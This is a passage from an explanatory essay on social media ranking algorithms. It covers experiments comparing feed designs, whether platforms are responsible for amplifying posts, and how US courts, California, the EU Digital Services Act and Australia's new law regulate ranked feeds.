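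Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested rankings of posts in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). Nearly 500 people first responded to short posts on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then saw feeds made from those posts and reported their beliefs before and after. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* beliefs, the five rankings were:

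- random order;
- total engagement;
- personalized engagement, which favoured posts approved by the participant's political side;
- bridging, which favoured posts approved by both liberals and conservatives;
- intelligence-based ranking.

In the experiment reported in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), participants thought well of the posts they saw when the feed was ranked by personalized engagement, but they formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs than under any other ranking, including random order. Bridging and intelligence-based ranking had some of the intended benefits, but these varied by topic. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a popular kind of ranking can damage judgement than that a replacement would reliably improve it. It also used a miniature platform, where people had no friends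 to follow and no reason to come back.

Burton acknowledges that accuracy can conflict with other goals. A system that optimized for accuracy might give less visibility to people it expected to be wrong, which would make public discussion less inclusive. Optimizing for agreement might hide a truth that only one side accepts. Burton thinks paternalism is less of a problem on forecasting sites, because people there already want to be right and the site can explain its method. That defence is weaker on a general platform, where many people only want to relax.

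### The two posts under each standard

The table applies each standard to the flood warning and the hostile post from the start of this section.

| Standard or position | Flood warning, +300% | Hostile post, +30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral order (strict version) | A large wrong | A small wrong |
| Endorsed preferences | Acceptable if people want warnings, even if they never "like" them | Wrong for readers who click but would rather not see it |
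| Equal treatment | Wrong if equally urgent warnings for other towns get no such help | Wrong if equally hostile posts from the other party get less |
| Injury | Prevents harm, unless it is false or out of date | Wrong if it adds to threats or violence |
| Just distribution of attention | Good if it reaches the people at risk | Hard to defend if it crowds out matters the public needs to discuss |
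| Users' choices | Acceptable if users accept ranked feeds | Acceptable to willing readers, but they can't consent for its targets |
| Editorial freedom | The platform may promote it | The platform may promote it, and others may condemn the choice |
| Collective judgement | Good if it makes people's beliefs about the danger more accurate | Bad unless it also tells readers something true that they had missed |

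The two percentages are enough to judge harm only under the strict demand for a neutral order, and by that standard the flood warning is the worse case. Any other standard requires facts that the percentages leave out. If 29,000 of the warning's 30,000 extra readers live nowhere near the river, the ranking system has mostly failed to direct the warning to people who need it, despite the +300%. If the system shows the warning a day late, it may send people onto roads that are already flooded.

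The size of the amplification figure is useful once a standard has identified something wrong. If the hostile post leads to threats, 30,000 extra readers are worse than 3,000. When judging injury, the number of extra readers matters more than the ratio, and that number is the same for both posts.

### Designing a ranking, foreseeing its effects and leaving it alone

In 2018, Facebook itself chose to give a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, so it was responsible for that design, whatever it hoped to achieve.

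Whether Facebook should have foreseen the spread of misinformation depends on what it knew and what it could have tested before the launch. A company can be responsible for foreseeable effects even if it didn't intend them. A company with billions of users has more reason to test for such effects than a small forum does, because its mistakes affect more people and it has the staff to look for them.

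Facebook learned in 2019 what the formula was promoting, so leaving it unchanged until 2020 was also a decision. Good intentions in 2018 could excuse the original mistake but not an unnecessary delay in correcting it. The company could reasonably take some time to test a replacement, but outsiders can't judge how much time it needed without its records.

If knowing about a harm makes a company more responsible for it, the company might prefer not to investigate. Companies should therefore also be blamed for avoidable ignorance, so that one that never checks what its ranking promotes is no better off than one that checks and finds a problem.

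The company may also say that the harm comes from its users, who write the hostile posts and reward them. Lazar compares platforms with governments, which have to protect people from one another even when they did not create the danger. Holding users responsible also need not reduce the platform's responsibility. Someone who posts a threat can be fully responsible for it while the platform is responsible for showing it to 30,000 more people.

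How much a company is to blame for keeping a harmful ranking depends on the alternatives. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, both a chronological feed and one that diversified extreme content showed people less contentious material, and users still had a positive experience. This weakens the defense that users would be unhappy with any other feed.

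Alternatives can still have drawbacks. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook, which would lower the company's income. Lost income may be a fair reason to leave a trivial harm uncorrected, but it is a weak reason to continue a serious one. In a later experiment, hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression. A company that learns of a harm therefore has a duty to look for a better ranking and test it, but not to adopt the first one that critics suggest.

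## How laws and courts treat amplification

A law can forbid platforms from amplifying a post only if a court can tell when amplification has happened. Stray and colleagues argued in 2022 that the word "amplification" is too imprecise for this, because it has three common meanings and a judge would have to find something different under each. At the time, several bills in the US Congress and the draft of the European Union's Digital Services Act used the word without defining it precisely.

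### What a judge would have to find

If a law defines amplification as reach, a judge only has to find that the platform showed the post, and perhaps how many people it was shown to. But a ban on amplifying a type of content then becomes almost a ban on the content itself. One American bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, covered algorithms that made some information more prominent "with respect to other information". Space in a feed is limited, so showing any post makes it more prominent than the posts left out. A platform might even be liable for failing to suppress a post.

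If amplification means extra reach, the judge has to choose a baseline, a way of counting exposure and a threshold. Stray and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a defamatory article as amplified if over 10% more people see it than would have under the baseline. Suppose 11,500 people saw the article, and experts estimate that 10,000 would have seen it in a chronological feed and 14,000 under the platform's previous algorithm. The article's reach was 15% above the first baseline and 18% below the second, so whether it counts as amplified depends on which one the judge picks. The experts also may not be independent, since many researchers who can make such estimates work for platforms or closely with them.

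If amplification means a lack of user control, a judge has to decide what the user asked for. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act exempted rankings that a reasonable user would find obvious, such as by date, average rating or number of views, and results that the user had "specifically" searched for. If someone searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians, it is unclear whether they asked for them. The malicious algorithms bill used another test, which was whether a recommendation relied on information specific to an individual. Read literally, this test covers a chronological feed, because a follow list is specific to its owner.

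Stray and colleagues recommend that lawmakers drop the word "amplification" and state their goal instead. A legislature worried about posts that spread too fast could require a "circuit breaker", which makes a post harder to share or triggers a review once the post passes a set number of views. A court could check compliance by counting views, without estimating what would have happened under another algorithm.

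### Section 230 and the First Amendment

In the United States, two legal protections limit what courts and legislatures can do about ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a newspaper prints a libellous letter, the victim can sue the newspaper, but the victim of a libellous Facebook post generally has to sue its author rather than Facebook. The immunity doesn't cover what the company itself says. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to regulate speech, including an editor's decisions about what to print.

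In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Court left the Section 230 question open because the family's claim seemed likely to fail anyway. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it held that hosting the group's posts and recommending them with algorithms that treated them like any other content did not amount to aiding another Islamic State attack.

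*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It said it was not deciding whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave.

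Weeks later, the federal Third Circuit appeals court applied this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, recommending a video is the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. It allowed much of her mother's lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

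Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit considered a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. It held that Section 230 barred the claim because arranging and ranking other people's posts is part of publishing them. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the same position.

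Even when a company has no immunity, a plaintiff has to prove that it caused the injury, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. A large amplification ratio may not meet that standard. Suppose ranking raised a dangerous video's reach among children from 10,000 to 15,000, a ratio of +50%. If the 10,000 children who would have seen it anyway are all among the 15,000, only one in three viewers saw it because of ranking. Showing that a particular child probably did would take a ratio above +100%.

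One in three is a minimum, because ranking may also have replaced some of the original viewers with others. The child's records would be better evidence than any average, because they could show whether she had searched for the video, followed its author or received it from a friend.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Many plaintiffs now sue platforms for allegedly addictive design rather than for the posts they promoted. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reported that the Ninth Circuit had let 2,400 such lawsuits proceed in August without ruling on whether Section 230 bars them. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that Meta had appealed too early, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not stop a case from going to trial.

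Meta responds that design and content can't be separated. After a Los Angeles court found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta argued that she had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). It has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

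Meta's argument has some merit, because an endless feed would not addict anyone without content. The way a feed selects and orders posts also affects how long people stay, as Meta's own 2020 experiment showed. Plaintiffs still have to connect a design feature to an injury, and extra time on an app is not an injury in itself.

### Addictive feeds for minors

Some states regulate ranked feeds directly. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or prioritizes users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. It makes exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the viewer has asked to see, so platforms can still show minors a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Until January 2027, the restriction applies only to users a platform knows are minors.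 After that, platforms must also take reasonable steps to determine whether a user is a minor. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, objects that the definition covers practically any personalized recommendation system. He also criticizes a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds and warns that checking ages will destroy users' privacy.

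NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued soon after California's addictive-feeds law passed (Techdirt, *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024)). The Ninth Circuit rejected most of its challenge in 2025, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, calling personalized feeds a "mirror" of users' interests, not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026)). The judge later refused again (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

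The ruling depends on a question that *Moody* left open, and the facts about ranking don't clearly settle it. A feed reflects the company's choices as well as the user's behaviour, because the company sets the weights. Facebook, for example, chose to promote posts by giving reshares heavy weight. That choice concerned types of response rather than the content of posts, so it may not be the kind of editorial standard that the Supreme Court had in mind. Demoting misinformation or insults is closer to an editor's judgement, and most large platforms rank partly by response and partly by content in the same feed.

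The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In September, law professors including the dean of UC Berkeley's law school told the court that the First Amendment protects decisions about how to combine individual messages, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether an algorithm's output counts as speech. It argues that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*).

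Each side's argument about one protection can weaken its position on the other. If a feed is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it from laws like California's, but under *Anderson* the company loses its immunity when a recommendation injures someone. If the feed only reflects users' behaviour, the state can regulate it more easily, but a company facing a lawsuit has a stronger argument that it only published other people's posts.

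Some states restrict minors' access to social media as a whole, so their laws don't need to define a ranked feed. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in a case over such a law. Masnick and Gellis cover the decision on Techdirt under the heading of moral panic.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates how platforms manage ranking instead of forbidding them to amplify particular posts. Four of its articles matter most here:

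- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count more than others. If there are several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily.
- Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. The assessment has to consider the design of recommender systems.
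- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.
- Article 40 gives regulators, and researchers whom they have vetted, access to internal data for studying these risks. It also covers researchers' access to public data.

Smaller platforms have only the duties in Article 27, and the smallest companies are exempt even from those. The final text of Article 34 still mentions "amplification" without defining it. A platform can therefore report that it has assessed the amplification of illegal content without naming a baseline, so two platforms' reports may not be comparable.

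A feed without profiling can rank posts by popularity as well as by date, because European law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. When the rules took effect for the largest platforms in 2023, TikTok offered a feed of videos popular locally and around the world, while Meta let users see Reels and Stories from followed accounts, newest first. Measured against these feeds, the same video could be amplified on one platform and suppressed on the other.

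Article 38 also doesn't require platforms to make the alternative feed the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its feeds that don't use profiling easier to reach, and to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching users back to the profiled ones. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta appealed.

In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the EU's rules for very large platforms. It fined X €120 million over its blue verification marks, its archive of advertisements and its obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. None of these violations concerned what X's algorithm promotes. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to X's recommender systems, including its switch to a Grok-based one. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025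 over researchers' access to data, and against TikTok in February 2026 over the addictive design of its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer before any final decision.

This order of events makes sense because the Commission needs access to data before it can show that ranking endangers elections, which requires evidence about a feed that nobody has seen. It can establish that a company refused a researcher's request by reading the correspondence.

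### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 that included a plan called "My Feed, My Way". In their announcement, *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users over 16 could opt in to personalized recommendations or opt out and see content from the friends and creators they follow.

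Hutchinson's article for Social Media Today described Australia's opt-out as a move to chronological defaults, but the announcement doesn't mention chronological order. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the opt-out determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the platform orders them. Unless later rules forbid it, Facebook could comply by removing the posts that ranking adds from strangers while still ranking friends' posts by predicted engagement.

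The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) did not spell out the choice, but it gave the minister power to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools". Under the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select and display material using any information associated with a user's account. As in the American bill, that would seem to include a follow list, so the minister's rules will have to define more clearly what users are opting out of.

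Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Greens supported it in return for higher penalties. The maximum for a breach is now A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. GeekRadar reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care and a government consultation on the rules for feeds, so Australians don't have the new choice yet.

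Many academics support the law, according to Cyber Daily, but campaigners wanted it to go further. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that they had asked for chronological feeds by default, with recommendations only for users who opted in, and that most experts also preferred an opt-in model. The two designs could have very different results. If 30% of users never respond to the notification, the default determines which feed they get.

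Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador said vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. These objections apply mainly to the wider duty of care, which requires platforms to protect people from listed kinds of harmful material. They apply less to letting users choose a feed, since that removes no posts.

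Michael Davis, a law researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), criticized the draft for protecting children from harmful design features but adults only from seriously harmful material and conduct. He expected this to encourage platforms to take posts down instead of changing their systems. He also saw little sign that the duty would cover risks to elections or media freedom, which are central to the European law.

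### What each kind of rule requires someone to measure

Laws on ranking can target content, design, defaults or disclosure. Checking whether a company obeyed a rule usually takes different evidence from checking whether the rule helped.

| Target | Example | To check compliance | To judge the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A ban on amplifying health misinformation | Which posts are misinformation, and their exposure under ranking and a baseline | Whether fewer people see or believe it |
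| Design | California's limits on addictive feeds | Which data the feed uses, and which users are minors | Whether minors are better off than with the old feed |
| Defaults | Australia's choice of feed | Which feed opens, and whether the user's choice lasts | What people choose, see and do afterwards |
| Disclosure | Article 27 of the Digital Services Act | Whether the explanation matches the running system | Whether users or researchers can act on it |

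Only the rule on content requires a comparison with a counterfactual feed to establish a violation, and it also requires accurate content labels. A regulator could avoid the need for a counterfactual feed by limiting total views instead, but that limit would also apply to posts that spread only because users shared them.

A rule on default feeds is the easiest to check. An inspector can select the feed of followed accounts and see whether the app still opens to it the next day. Disclosure rules are harder to check because outsiders can't verify a company's explanation without access to the system or its data. Weatherall, Angus and Carah, three Australian academics, want researchers to be able to export platform data and publish their findings without restrictions. They also want users to have stronger rights to donate their own data.

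Design rules involve both how the software works, such as whether a feed uses a child's viewing history, and whether that feature harms the child, which depends on what would have happened without it. A legislature can ban the feature without determining whether it causes harm, as California did, or require companies to assess the risk, as the EU did. A ban is easier to enforce but also applies where the feature does no harm. A risk assessment can be more precise, but the regulated company does most of the measuring.

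Researchers could use Australia's transition period to measure the effect of a default. If platforms introduced the notification at randomly chosen times in different regions, researchers could compare regions that had it with regions that didn't have it yet. Using whole regions would also reduce distortion from interference between users. But researchers would need records of what Australians saw before the change, and they can't collect those afterwards.
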